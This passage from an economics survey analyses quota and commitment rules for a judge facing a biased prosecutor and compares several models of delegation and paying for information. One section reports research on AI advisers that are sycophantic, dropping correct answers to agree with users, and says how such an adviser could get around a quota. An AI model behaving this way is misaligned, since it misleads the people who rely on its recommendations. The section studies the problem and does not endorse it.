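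A judge who keeps a fixed quota does not learn from past cases. If every prosecutor reveals the truth, he loses 0.075 per case for as long as the quota stays at 22.5 per cent. He can do better by using his records. The quota gives prosecutors no reason to hold back, so the experiments they run are good evidence of what they can do, and after enough cases he could base a prior on them. He would have to use it carefully, because prosecutors who expected their choices to affect the next quota would again have a reason to hide their best tests.

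## When does a fixed quota stop being the best rule?

The case for the 22.5 per cent quota assumes that the prosecutor's bias could be of any size and in either direction, that it is the same for guilty and innocent defendants, and that she cares at least a little about just verdicts. It also assumes that the judge can see which experiment she ran and will keep his promise. If any of these assumptions fails, the best quota may change, or another rule may do better.

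### If the judge knows the direction of the bias

Most judges could guess that a prosecutor likes convictions. Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor's bonus b for a conviction is not negative, but doesn't know how large it is or what she can investigate. Bergemann and colleagues do not study this case, but a simple example shows that the judge can do better than every fixed quota.

He lets the conviction rate rise with the quality of the evidence. Let x be the information value of the experiment she runs: the payoff he would get from it if he could respond freely, minus the 0.7 he gets without evidence. He commits to convicting a share

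c(x) = 0.15 + x/2

of defendants, starting with the most incriminated. The rate is 15 per cent if there is no investigation (x = 0) and 30 per cent after full revelation (x = 0.3).

The prosecutor now has no reason to hide good evidence. If she chose an experiment with a lower x than the judge's favourite, she would get fewer convictions, so she would do this only if it made his verdicts under the rule more accurate, which would help him too. The agency loss is therefore never positive, and his regret is at most the decision loss at his favourite experiment.

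To find the largest possible decision loss, we again need to consider only tests with two signals, because merging two signals that call for the same verdict leaves x unchanged.

Take convicting too rarely first. If a test incriminates a share p of defendants, x is the share who are guilty and incriminated minus the share who are innocent and incriminated. Since only 0.3 are guilty, p can be at most 0.6 − x. The judge convicts c(x) of these p defendants and so loses a fraction 1 − c(x)/p of the test's value. The loss is largest when p = 0.6 − x, which gives a regret of

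x × [1 − (0.15 + x/2)/(0.6 − x)] = 1.5x(0.3 − x)/(0.6 − x).

This peaks at x = 0.6 − √0.18, or about 0.176, where it equals 0.077.

The regret from convicting too often is largest when the investigation proves the guilt of a share x of defendants and reveals nothing about the others. This regret is (0.15 − x/2)(0.4 + x)/(1 − x), which is at most about 0.060. The rising rate therefore has a worst-case regret of 0.077, compared with 0.090 for the best fixed quota. The next table compares the two rules when the prosecutor can run either the experiment shown or no experiment.

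| Experiment | x | Rising conviction rate | Regret, rising rate | Regret, 22.5% quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 15% | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| Forensic test | 0.14 | 22% | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Footage search | 0.15 | 22.5% | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Test that incriminates all of the guilty and 18% of the innocent | 0.176 | 23.8% | 0.077 | 0.082 |
| DNA test | 0.232 | 26.6% | 0.064 | 0.090 |
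| Full revelation | 0.30 | 30% | 0 | 0.075 |

The judge can do better than the straight line by setting the rate at each x so that the two errors are equally bad. The rate is then 1.4x(0.6 − x)/(0.24 + 1.2x − 2x²), and his worst-case regret falls to about 0.066. Because this rate is zero at x = 0, he no longer has to convict anyone at random when the prosecutor finds nothing.

This is consistent with Theorem 1, whose proof needs an adversary who can make the sender dislike whatever becomes more common after good evidence. A judge who is sure of the direction has ruled that sender out. If he is wrong, his regret can be higher than under the myopic rule. For example, under the straight-line rule, a prosecutor who could reveal everything but has a b below −2.4 investigates nothing, to keep the conviction rate at 15 per cent. The judge then gets 0.64 instead of 1, a regret of 0.36.

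Knowing a limit on the size of the bias can help the judge even if he doesn't know its direction. Suppose he is sure that b lies between −β and β, where β is at most 1. If he follows the evidence, his worst-case regret is 0.6β/(1 + β). One worst case is a prosecutor with b = β who could prove the guilt of a share x of defendants but can also run the classical signal, which convicts 60 per cent. She prefers the classical signal when x is at most β(0.6 − x). Following the evidence, the myopic rule, therefore beats the best quota when β is below about 0.18, which means the prosecutor would give up fewer than 18 just verdicts for 100 extra convictions.

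Frankel reaches a similar conclusion about delegation. His proof that strict quotas give the best guarantee requires a "rich" set of possible preferences, including some extreme ones. If the school knows that a teacher differs from it only in her preferred average grade and in how widely she likes to spread grades, its best rule is to fix the mean and variance of the grades and let her choose the rest.

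### If the bias depends on the truth

Partial alignment requires the prosecutor's bonus to be the same whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Bergemann and colleagues say this might fail for lobbyists, because a lobbyist's preferred policy may vary with the state of the economy.

Theorem 3 in their paper removes the restriction and allows the sender's payoff to be any function of the action and the state. A quota is still optimal, but it must now suit the least informative experiment. In the courtroom, where the prosecutor may be unable to investigate, the judge should convict nobody. If the law required the forensic test in every case, he should convict 28 per cent of defendants.

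The worst-case regret is the receiver's payoff from full information minus his payoff from the minimum experiment, u*(π₁) − u*(π₀). For the judge this is 0.3, or 0.16 if the forensic test is mandatory. Commitment no longer lowers worst-case regret, because the myopic rule meets the same bound. A receiver who follows the evidence always gets at least u*(π₀).

To prove that no rule does better, Bergemann and colleagues look for a sender who can run only the minimum experiment or reveal everything. They choose her preferences so that two things are true:

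- under the receiver's rule, she would rather run the minimum experiment;
- if he had known her preferences, he could have induced her to reveal the truth and then taken the best action in every state.

The receiver gets at most u*(π₀) under the first condition, and the second makes u*(π₁) the benchmark. Preferences that meet both conditions exist unless, in each state, the receiver's rule takes each action with the same frequency after both experiments. In that case he gains nothing from full revelation, and his regret is still at least as large.

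Suppose the judge uses the 22.5 per cent quota, and the prosecutor gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1.2 for convicting an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. She might prefer convicting the innocent because she is protecting some of the guilty. If she reveals the truth, the judge convicts 225 guilty defendants in every 1,000, and she gets 0.225 per defendant. If she investigates nothing, he fills the quota by lottery and she gets 0.225 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.2), or about 0.257, so she prefers not to investigate. A judge who knew her preferences would have promised to convict exactly the guilty if she revealed everything and nobody otherwise. She would then have revealed the truth for a payoff of 0.3, and he would have got 1. Under the quota he gets 0.61, so his regret is 0.39.

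The quota that was best under partial alignment is now worse than following the evidence. With two verdicts and two states, only the prosecutor's gains from a conviction matter. She gains g if the defendant is guilty and h if the defendant is innocent. Whenever g is greater than h, rescaling her payoffs turns her into a partially aligned prosecutor with some bonus b, and the quota works as before. Her bias can therefore vary with the truth, and the quota can fail only if she gains at least as much from convicting an innocent defendant as a guilty one.

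This condition is not enough when there are more than two states. The judge might care most about identifying dangerous defendants, while the prosecutor cares most about telling petty offenders from the innocent. The judge and prosecutor could then rank two tests differently even under the same quota.

### If the sender cares only about the action

Under a fixed quota, a prosecutor who cares only about convictions is indifferent among all her experiments, so the result depends on how she breaks the tie.

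If the prosecutor breaks ties in the judge's favour, the best quota is still 22.5 per cent. If she breaks them against him, Bergemann and colleagues show that the best quota is again the one that is best for the least informative experiment. In the courtroom example, that quota is zero. With a 22.5 per cent quota, a prosecutor who could reveal everything would investigate nothing, leaving the judge with 0.61 when he could have had 1. With a quota of zero, he gets 0.7 whatever she does, and his worst-case regret is 0.3.

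The benchmark remains high because a judge who knew what she wanted could still use the punitive rule. She would strictly prefer to comply, so ties would not matter.

According to Gao and Luo, an earlier version of Bergemann and colleagues' paper relied on the assumptions that the sender's preferences do not depend on the state and that the sender breaks ties in the receiver's favour. Partial alignment makes the second assumption unnecessary.

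A judge who knows the direction of her bias can also use the rising conviction rate, under which a prosecutor who cares only about convictions strictly prefers experiments with a higher x. The prosecutor may still be indifferent between two experiments with the same x, but the limit of 0.077 applies to both.

### If the judge may break his promise

After the DNA test, the judge is tempted to break the quota and convict everyone the test incriminates. If there was no investigation, he is tempted to acquit the people the quota requires him to convict by lottery.

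Suppose prosecutors think there is a probability t that the judge will break his promise and follow the evidence. Full revelation then raises the conviction rate by 0.3t compared with no investigation, so a prosecutor who dislikes convictions strongly enough will not investigate, however small t is. The judge's regret is then 0.39 − 0.09t, or about 0.389 if t is 1 per cent. In the worst case, a promise he keeps 99 per cent of the time is therefore worse than no promise, which leaves him with a regret of 0.3.

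But this outcome occurs only if b is below about −105. If the judge is sure that b lies between −10 and 10, a 1 per cent doubt can cause an agency loss of at most 0.06. Occasional lapses can cause large losses only if he takes the possibility of extreme biases seriously, and that possibility is also the main reason for using a quota.

A judge who keeps the quota except when there is no evidence can suffer regret even with less extreme prosecutors. If he acquits everyone when there has been no investigation, a prosecutor with b just below −1 will hide a full revelation that would have led to convictions in 22.5 per cent of cases, and the judge's regret is 0.3. Convicting some defendants by lottery when there is no evidence seems the most unfair part of the quota rule, but it stops this prosecutor from hiding the information.

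Some outside arrangement therefore has to hold the receiver to his rule. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that in repeated dealings, the advantage of moving first requires an explicit commitment device. Without one, the two sides are in effect bargaining over the experiment, and the receiver can threaten to ignore the sender. The judge would lose nothing by carrying out this threat, since he gets 0.7 whether he follows the classical signal or ignores it.

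A long relationship may discipline the agent, but only to a limited extent. In *Repeated Delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2018) study a principal who relies on an agent to assess a stream of projects, all of which the agent would like to adopt. The principal rewards her restraint today by allowing bad projects later, but he cannot commit to rewarding her indefinitely.

The receiver can also limit what he sees. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2019) shows that, under broad conditions, a receiver who chooses how much of a sender's message he can observe does as well as one who commits to a rule for responding to it. A court could try something similar by having a clerk apply the quota and give the judge only a recommendation for each defendant. The clerk recommends convicting 225 of the 368 defendants whom the DNA test incriminates and acquitting the other 775 defendants. The judge puts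 the probability of guilt at 0.816 for the first group and about 0.15 for the second, so he is content to follow both recommendations.

The clerk solves only part of the problem. If the judge knows that the prosecutor didn't investigate, he puts every defendant's probability of guilt at 0.3 and wants to ignore the recommendations to convict. The clerk would also have to hide from the judge whether the prosecutor had investigated.

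### If the judge cannot see the experiment

The punitive rule and the rising conviction rate both depend on the judge seeing which experiment the prosecutor ran. A quota depends less on this, because the judge uses the experiment only to match verdicts to signals.

With many cases and a partially aligned prosecutor, the judge may not need to see the experiment. Suppose he tells the prosecutor to name 225 of every 1,000 defendants for conviction. She cannot change the number, so she does best by running her most useful test and naming the defendants most likely to be guilty. The judge would have chosen the same verdicts under the quota. He lets her choose which defendants fill it, much as Frankel's school lets the teacher decide who gets which grade.

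Without a quota, hiding the experiment can greatly change the outcome. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives an example in which the prior probability of a good state is 1/4. The sender gets 1 if the receiver's belief that the state is good is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and 3 if it is at least 0.8. If the receiver could see the experiment, the sender would aim for posteriors of 0 and 0.8 and get an expected payoff of about 0.94.

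Suppose the sender learns in private and can either stay silent or prove that the probability of a good state is at least 0.5. If the receiver took this proof to mean that the probability was 0.8, she could secretly run a weaker experiment that produced the proof more often. He therefore takes it to mean 0.5, the lowest probability it allows. In equilibrium she runs an experiment with posteriors of 0 and 0.5, and her expected payoff falls to 0.5.

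Escudé also finds that a receiver should want the sender to be able to prove only that the state is certainly good, because she then has to learn the whole truth to persuade him of anything. In the courtroom, a prosecutor who could run any experiment but prove only certain guilt would reveal everything, and a judge with no commitment power would get 1. This arrangement, like the threat to acquit unless she fully reveals the truth, fails if she has no perfect test, so the quota is still useful then.

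### Cutting staff across divisions

In Bergemann and colleagues' example of staff cuts, the chief executive sets a quota and dismisses, say, 10 per cent of each division whatever the evaluations show. A manager's evaluations therefore affect only who leaves.

This argument fits best if each employee is a separate case and the two actions are to keep or dismiss. Bergemann and colleagues instead define the state as the productivity of the whole division and the action as the number of people dismissed. In that version, a flat 10 per cent cut is the same action every time, regardless of the evaluations. Suppose strong and weak divisions are equally likely, and a strong one should lose 5 per cent of its staff and a weak one 15 per cent. The flat cut is then always wrong by 5 percentage points. A more useful quota would give each division an even chance of either cut before the evidence comes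 in, then use the evaluation to choose between them.

The quota also has to bind each manager separately. Suppose the chief executive gives the deeper cut to whichever of two divisions looks weaker, and each starts with a 50 per cent chance of being strong. If the second manager provides no information, her division stays at 50 per cent. The first manager can design an evaluation that raises her own division's chance of being strong to 51 per cent about 98 times in 100 and otherwise shows that it is weak. She then almost always escapes the deeper cut, although the evaluation reveals very little. The total cut is fixed, but she can influence her share, so her preference about the size of her team matters again.

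A fixed quota works badly in small divisions, as it does with small batches of defendants. Suppose each employee has a 10 per cent chance of being someone the firm should dismiss, and evaluations are perfect. A division of 20 that must dismiss exactly two people will make about one wrong decision on average, and a division of 200 that must dismiss 20 will make between three and four. Ball and Kattwinkel's limit on such errors implies that if a doctor with 200 patients must prescribe each of three medicines a fixed number of times, at most 10 per cent of patients will get the wrong one on average. The quota may also be wrong because the designer misjudged the population. If it underestimates the need for one of the medicines by 1 percentage point, some patients will still get the wrong one even when there are many patients, but fewer than 2 per cent.

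Whether the firm can observe how the manager gathers information matters less. Escudé also uses the example of empire-building managers and assumes that they gather information without much scrutiny. This does little harm under a dismissal quota if the manager would rather lose weak employees than strong ones. But if she wants to protect friends who perform poorly, or to get rid of strong employees who might replace her, her bias depends on the truth in the harmful way. She would then prefer an evaluation that revealed nothing, and the quota would force the firm to dismiss people based on it.

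### AI advisers that prefer to agree

In Bergemann and colleagues' AI example, a user relies on an AI system whose training may have biased it towards agreeable or confident answers. The user is the receiver and the system is the sender. The experiment is the process that produces a recommendation, including the system's instructions, sources and tools. A quota might be to approve 5 per cent of flagged transactions or to recommend surgery in 30 per cent of borderline cases.

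The central theorem covers a bias towards certain recommendations that is equally strong whatever the truth is. Bergemann and colleagues accept that the strength of some known biases depends on the truth, and that Theorem 3 would apply to those. Recent evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, is mixed.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compared language models' answers with and without a hint of what the user believed. The models gave in more often when their original answer was wrong, though they also abandoned some correct answers. Sycophancy therefore varies with correctness, but the underlying bias could still be constant. An adviser with a constant bonus for agreeing would also give in more often when unsure, because it would expect to lose less accuracy.

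Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found components inside the models that carry a user's stated opinion into the search for an answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact, roughly as one would expect if the bias were a separate term added to a payoff for accuracy. But when the user only asked something like "Are you sure?", a different set of components suppressed the model's original correct answer, which looks less like the effect of a constant bonus.

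A quota on approvals may not stop an adviser from favouring the user's opinion, even when the adviser's bonus for agreeing is constant. If the user hints at which transactions look harmless, the adviser can please him by approving those and rejecting others, without changing the total number of approvals. The quota removes a bias towards saying yes, but to remove the bias towards agreeing with him, the user would also have to keep his opinion to himself.

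The adviser must also respond to the quota, either because its instructions mention the limit or because later training takes it into account. Otherwise the quota restricts the user's decisions without improving the evidence.

Bergemann and colleagues argue that the user can observe the experiment, since companies can log and audit an AI system's instructions, sources and tools, but they concede that he usually cannot verify how informative the process is. But in their formal model, observing an experiment means knowing which posteriors it produces, so a log alone is not enough. When the user's only choice is whether to approve, a ranking of the cases from most to least deserving is enough. A partially aligned adviser that responds to the quota has no reason to distort that ranking.

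## How do other models handle an agent whose options, costs or evidence are unknown?

The quota rule suits a judge who knows neither the prosecutor's bias nor her options, and who can influence her only through his verdicts. Economists have also studied decision-makers who know what the other party wants, who can pay her, or who are unsure about the prior rather than her options. They usually call the receiver the principal and the sender the agent. Unlike a judge using a quota, the principal in these models treats the agent according to the quality of what she brings.

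### Projects the principal has not heard of

Guo and Shmaya study a principal who must choose among projects that only the agent knows about. For example, a university lets a department propose candidates for a post. The department can hide a candidate but cannot invent one. The university sees what a proposed candidate is worth to each side, and can then approve the candidate, leave the post empty, or decide by lottery. The university's regret is the value of the best available candidate minus the expected value of the one it appoints.

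Suppose each candidate is worth between 0 and 1 to the university and between 0.5 and 1 to the department, and an empty post is worth nothing to either. The department may share none of the university's aims, so a fixed approval rate would be useless. The department would always propose its own favourite, even if that candidate were worthless to the university and it had to hide an ideal one.

Suppose candidate A is worth 1 to the department and 0.5 to the university, while B is worth 0.5 to the department and 1 to the university. If the university always approves A, a department with both candidates hides B, and the university's regret is 0.5. If it always rejects A, its regret is also 0.5 when A is the only candidate. If it instead approves A half the time, the department expects 0.5 from proposing A, the same as from proposing B, so it is willing to propose B when it has both. The university's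 regret is then 0.25 when A is the only candidate.

The best rule for single proposals has two tiers. In this example, the university approves anyone worth at least 2/3 to it. It approves any other candidate with probability 0.5/u, where u is the candidate's value to the department. The university must approve a mediocre candidate less often when the department values that candidate more, because the department is then more tempted to hide a better one. Worst-case regret is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the best rule without lotteries.

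The university can reduce its worst-case regret further if the department may propose several people. When the department proposes A alone, the university now approves with probability 0.67. When it proposes both, the university appoints A with probability 0.34 and B with probability 0.66. The department's expected payoff is 0.67 either way, so it has no reason to hide B, and the university's regret is at most 0.17 in both cases. The university's worst-case regret over all possible sets of candidates is also 0.17.

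If the department can propose only one candidate, the university can make A less attractive only by sometimes leaving the post empty. When the list also includes B, the university can appoint B instead, which gives the department the same expected payoff and is better for the university. Guo and Shmaya show that two proposals are enough to reach the lowest worst-case regret: the candidate the department would have proposed alone, and the university's favourite among those available.

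In the persuasion model, by contrast, reports from the sender do not lower worst-case regret. The university knows what each candidate is worth to the department, so it can work out how much it must promise to keep the department from hiding any candidate. A judge who does not know the size or direction of the bias cannot do this calculation.

The university must also be able to commit to appointing A some of the time when B is on the list. If it can commit to leaving the post empty but not to passing over the better candidate, it does no better than with single proposals.

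Organisations rarely approve projects at random, but their procedures can have a similar effect. Guo and Shmaya point to a survey of twelve large manufacturers that Marc Ross published in 1986. It describes an imaginary employee who knows several ways to cut a heater's energy costs but can propose only one. The division can approve a project that costs less than $1 million, but a bigger one must go to a corporate committee, which requires enthusiastic support from several managers. Such support is hard to win for a project that only cuts costs, so the employee proposes the small one. The lower chance of approval for a large project offsets the temptation to propose it.

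### Unknown tests when the judge knows the bias

In Gan and Li's model, the principal knows the agent's preferences and has a prior over her options. The principal also knows that the possible sets of options are nested, meaning that a more capable agent can do everything a less capable one can.

A prosecutor with a good test must therefore expect at least as many convictions as a less capable prosecutor, or she will hide the test. Gan and Li show that this is essentially the only constraint on the principal. He can first choose how much to promise each type of agent, then find the way to deliver it that is best for him.

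If the principal knew what the agent could do, he would offer her a particular payoff. Where that payoff rises with her ability, he can still offer it without knowing her ability. Where it falls, he has to promise the same payoff over a range of abilities, which gives some agents more than he would like and others less. The best rule consists only of these two kinds of ranges.

In the persuasion example, where the prosecutor cares only about convictions, the conviction rate the judge would offer falls as her tests improve, from 42 per cent when they are barely useful to 30 per cent when they are perfect. The best rule therefore sets one conviction rate for every prosecutor whose test is at least 70 per cent accurate. Gan and Li call it a quota rule with a minimum standard. The judge convicts the defendants most likely to be guilty first and stops at the quota. He never convicts anyone whose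 probability of guilt is below one half, so a prosecutor with no useful test gets no convictions.

Suppose some prosecutors have a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike, and the rest have a perfect test. The judge would like to convict 38 per cent of defendants in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, but he must pick one rate.

| Conviction rate | Judge's payoff, 80% test | Judge's payoff, perfect test |
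|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.800 | 0.920 |
| 30% | 0.779 | 1.000 |

At the higher rate, a prosecutor with a perfect test adds eight innocent defendants to the 30 guilty ones in every 100, and the judge convicts all 38. This is necessary to get her to use the better test. He should choose the higher rate if fewer than about one prosecutor in five has a perfect test, and the lower rate otherwise. Better technology can therefore hurt prosecutors, because as perfect tests spread, the rate drops from 38 to 30 per cent even for those whose own tests have not improved.

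With the minimum standard, the judge doesn't have to convict people with some probability when there is no evidence. He can use this standard only because he knows that this prosecutor wants convictions.

The judge can choose this type of rule without a prior but needs one to set the level of the quota. Gan and Li prove that the undominated rules are exactly those made up of the two kinds of stretch. For any other rule, some rule of this type gives the principal at least as much under every distribution of abilities and strictly more under some.

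### Paying an expert with unknown experiments

Suppose now that the judge can hire an investigator who does not care about the verdict but finds investigating costly, and that the truth about each defendant eventually comes out. *Robust incentives for information acquisition* (Carroll, 2019) studies a principal in the judge's position who hires an expert. The principal knows some of the experiments the expert can run and what they cost her, but she may have others. He can make her payment depend on her report and on the truth, but he cannot pay her less than zero. Each contract guarantees him some payoff, after payment, whatever other experiments she has, and he chooses the contract with the highest guarantee.

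A simple way to get a guarantee is to pay the expert a share of the principal's payoff. *Robust Incentives for Effort* (Carroll, 2013) explains why this works. Suppose the judge knows that the investigator can learn the truth at a cost of 0.01, and he promises her a tenth of his payoff, or 0.1 for each just verdict.

1. If she runs the known investigation, every verdict is just and she gets 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09.
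2. If she does something else, it must be worth at least 0.09 to her, so her expected payment must be at least 0.09.
3. Her payment is a tenth of the judge's payoff before payment, so at least 90 per cent of verdicts must be just.
4. The judge keeps nine-tenths of this payoff, so he gets at least 0.81.

Without her help he would get 0.7. The guarantee cannot be higher under this contract, because she might have a free shortcut that leads to the right verdict only slightly more than 90 per cent of the time, and she would prefer it to the full investigation. With a share of s, the guarantee is (1 − s)(1 − 0.01/s), which is highest when s is 0.1. If the share is smaller, she may settle for worse evidence, and if it is larger, the judge gives away too much.

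In Carroll's model, the expert may decline to run even the experiment the principal knows about, so the principal's guaranteed payoff depends on how well he motivates the expert. Max-min is therefore more useful here than in the persuasion model, where it ranks following the evidence and ignoring it equally.

Motivating the expert with a plain share of profits can be expensive, because it also rewards her for profits the principal would have made anyway. For example, a firm must choose one of three products, and the two possible states of demand are equally likely.

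| Product | Profit if demand is high | Profit if demand is low |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 100 |
| C | 110 | 0 |

The firm wants to pay the expert a tenth of the profit from the product she recommends, after deducting a fixed amount for each state. The deduction cannot exceed the lowest profit in that state, or her payment could be negative. With all three products on the list, the firm can deduct 60 when demand is high but nothing when it is low. An expert who learns the state then gets 7.5 on average, compared with 5 if she guesses.

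If the firm bases her pay only on A and B, it can deduct 60 in both states. She then gets 4 if she learns the truth and 2 if she guesses. Her reward for learning falls only from 2.5 to 2, while the firm's bill falls from 7.5 to 4. The firm can still sell C if her report shows C is best. Carroll calls this a restricted-investment contract and proves that, under quite general conditions, a contract of this form gives the principal the best guarantee.

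A quota would not help here, because an investigator who does not care about verdicts has no reason to pay for evidence, even if the judge fixes the number of convictions in advance. The contract gives her a stake in good decisions, which the prosecutor already has under partial alignment. But a share of the judge's payoff could not replace the quota when the sender's bias can be arbitrarily large, because whatever share the judge offered, some prosecutor would care more about the number of convictions.

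Carroll's principal needs to know at least one experiment. In *Incentivizing Information Acquisition with Worst-Case Guarantees* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who never finds out what information his experts could get or what it costs them. They minimise the principal's worst-case regret relative to the first-best outcome, and show that paying each expert a fixed fraction of profits limits this regret.

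For example, suppose profits are zero without information and at most 1 with it. If the firm pays the expert a share s of profits, it may pay up to s for information that cost her nothing. It may also miss a gain of up to 1 − s, because she will not gather information that costs slightly more than her share. A share of one half limits the firm's regret to 0.5 in either case.

### Paying researchers with unknown costs

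*Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers* (Yoder, 2022) also lets the principal pay the researcher, but this principal has a prior and maximises expected payoff. There are two states, and the researcher can run any experiment. Its cost is proportional to how much it reduces uncertainty on average, and only the researcher knows her own rate. She cannot hide or falsify the result.

Suppose the judge measures uncertainty by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the probability of guilt. This is 0.21 at the prior of 0.3 and zero when he is certain. Three-quarters of investigators have a cost of 1 per unit of uncertainty they remove, and the rest have a cost of 1.25.

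If the judge knew each investigator's rate, he would pay the low-cost ones 0.21 to reveal the truth. He would ask the high-cost ones for posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 and pay them 0.15. But a low-cost investigator could pretend to be a high-cost one, run that investigation for 0.12 and keep the remaining 0.03. To prevent this, the judge would have to pay her an extra 0.03 for revealing the truth.

He does better by asking a high-cost investigator for less information. If her investigation produces posteriors of 0.25 and 0.75, it is worth only 0.05 to him instead of 0.20. However, a low-cost investigator now gains less than 0.006 by pretending to have high costs, so he can pay her less for the full truth. His expected gain after payments rises from 0.058 to 0.069.

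Yoder proves that the same pattern holds in general. Researchers with lower costs run more informative experiments in Blackwell's sense. Each researcher runs an experiment that is no more informative than the one the principal would choose if he knew her costs, and the researcher with the lowest cost runs exactly the one he would choose.

So far the judge has paid for a particular investigation. But he may see only its result and not know what the investigator would have found if things had gone differently. He could then pay as follows.

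| Posterior after the investigation | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 |
| 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 0.75 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.566 |

An investigator could undermine the plan by combining results meant for different people. For instance, she could run an investigation that either proves guilt or leaves a probability of 0.25. At these payments, a low-cost investigator would gain 0.006 from that, the same as from revealing the truth, and a high-cost one would lose money, so neither has a reason to depart from the plan. The judge pays the same on average as before. Yoder shows that with two states the principal can always find such payments, and therefore loses nothing by paying for results instead of methods.

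This equivalence can fail when there are more than two states. *Contracting with heterogeneous researchers* (Wang, 2025) finds that more capable researchers in that case choose more costly experiments, but not necessarily more informative ones. Paying for results achieves the same outcome as paying for the experiment only if the planned experiments satisfy a monotonicity condition.

Yoder also notes that if researchers differed only in which experiments they could run, and each experiment had a known cost that was the same for all of them, the principal could offer to pay exactly that cost. No researcher would gain by hiding an experiment, and the principal would keep the whole surplus. Unknown options are therefore harmless to a principal who can pay, knows the costs and faces a researcher who cares only about money. The judge has a harder problem because the prosecutor cares about the verdict,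 and the judge does not know how much.

A drug company that runs a subsidised trial also cares about the decision, because it wants approval. Yoder's results still hold for such researchers if the principal asks each one for a more costly experiment than the researcher with the next-higher costs would run without a subsidy.

### An unknown prior

The models so far hold the prior fixed. Gao and Luo (2023) let it vary in *Robust Information Acquisition Design*, a later version of their paper on prior-free persuasion. Like the judge, their designer commits to a rule before the sender chooses an experiment. He cannot pay her, he knows her preferences, and she can run any experiment. The designer and the sender know their common prior, but an outside observer does not.

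Gao and Luo ask which decision rules the designer can bring about under every prior. A decision rule gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "convict the guilty and acquit the innocent". If a rule is robust in this sense, two defendants who have done the same thing have the same probability of being convicted, however suspicious each looked at the start.

The argument has three steps.

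1. **Full revelation.** Suppose the designer can bring about a pattern with partial evidence. He can then also do it by asking for the whole truth and, in each state, using the same lottery over actions that the partial evidence led to. It is therefore enough to study rules that make the sender reveal everything.
2. **Punishing pooling.** A sender "pools" states when her evidence leaves doubt about which is true. The designer responds with the action she likes least at the resulting belief. Her best alternative to full revelation is then to reveal nothing, so at a given prior he only has to check that she prefers the pattern to the worst action at that prior.
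3. **Experiment neutrality.** A robust pattern must pass this check at every prior, and any belief could be the prior. If the pattern passes at every belief, the designer can use the same punishments for all priors. His action then depends only on the posterior and not on which experiment produced it.

For example, suppose the partially aligned prosecutor gets a bonus b of 0.2 for each conviction. She prefers to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and when there is doubt, she prefers a conviction if the probability of guilt is above 0.4. The judge can announce the following rule.

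| Posterior probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | Acquit |
| Above 0 but below 0.4 | Convict |
| From 0.4 to just below 1 | Acquit |
| 1 | Convict |

The prosecutor never produces the beliefs in the middle two rows, because she always does worse at them than she would by revealing the truth. The judge therefore never has to give the perverse-looking verdicts in those rows, which convict people who are probably innocent and acquit some who are probably guilty. The same rule works whether 3 or 90 per cent of defendants are guilty.

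The quota rule is not experiment-neutral. With a quota of 22.5 per cent, the judge convicts three-quarters of the defendants whom full revelation proves guilty but all of those whom the footage search proves guilty, even though the posterior is 1 in both cases. To keep the conviction rate constant, he must consider the whole experiment, not just the posterior. The best quota also changes with the prior.

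With two actions, Gao and Luo find that a pattern is robust if and only if it is "ordinally monotone". In the courtroom, this means the chance of conviction in every state where the prosecutor prefers conviction must be at least as high as in any state where she prefers acquittal. The condition depends only on which verdict she prefers in each state, not on how strongly she prefers it.

To see how a pattern can fail this test, suppose there are three kinds of defendant: gang leaders, police informants who have committed crimes, and innocent people. The judge wants to convict the leaders and the informants. The prosecutor gains 1 from convicting a leader or an innocent person and loses 1 from convicting an informant. The judge's pattern is not ordinally monotone, because it convicts informants, whom the prosecutor wants to protect, and acquits innocent people, whom the prosecutor wants to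 convict.

If there are 20 leaders and 10 informants in every 100 defendants, the judge can still achieve just verdicts. The prosecutor gains 10 from just verdicts and nothing if he acquits everyone, so a threat to acquit everyone makes her reveal the truth. But if there are 10 leaders and 20 informants, she loses 10 from just verdicts and would rather reveal nothing. Threatening to convict everyone does not help, because she would gain 60 if he did. Whether the judge can achieve just verdicts therefore depends on the prior.

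Gao and Luo apply the idea to school admissions, where an algorithm's treatment of exam results affects how much students reveal about their ability. They look for algorithms that send equally able students to the same school, whatever the school system believed about them beforehand. The matches must also be stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to the match they got. Essentially the only algorithm that meets both conditions is a version of deferred acceptance, a standard procedure in which students apply to schools in order of preference and each school holds the best applicants so far.

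These rules fail when the sender has no perfect test, as do other threats used to demand full revelation. Gao and Luo let the prior vary and keep every experiment available, whereas Bergemann and colleagues fix the prior and vary which experiments are available.

### The models side by side

The table lists what each principal does not know, what he can use to influence the agent, and the rule that results.

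| Model | Unknown to the principal | His tools | His aim | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Bias and experiments | Actions | Lowest worst-case regret | Fixed quota |
| Guo and Shmaya | Available projects | Approval, rejection and lotteries | Lowest worst-case regret | Approve good projects; approve others less often the more the agent wants them |
| Gan and Li, persuasion example | Experiments, with a prior over them | Actions | Highest expected payoff | Quota with a minimum standard |
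| Carroll | Some of the experiments and their costs | Payments that depend on the report and the truth | Highest guaranteed payoff | Share of the payoff from a restricted list of decisions |
| Yoder | Costs, with a prior over them | Payments for experiments or results | Highest expected payoff | Payments that lead lower-cost researchers to run more informative experiments |
| Gao and Luo | Nothing; only an outside observer does not know the prior | Actions | Same decisions in each state under every prior | Full revelation, with the worst action for the sender if any doubt remains |

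## What changes when the sender is the one who is uncertain?

The prosecutor, like the judge so far, may not know whom she is facing. If she runs the experiment that is best in the classical model, a small mistake about the judge can lose her every conviction. Several economists have therefore asked which experiment she should run when she is unsure of his preferences, his beliefs or his other sources of information. The judge in their models is myopic.

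### A sender who knows nothing about the receiver's preferences

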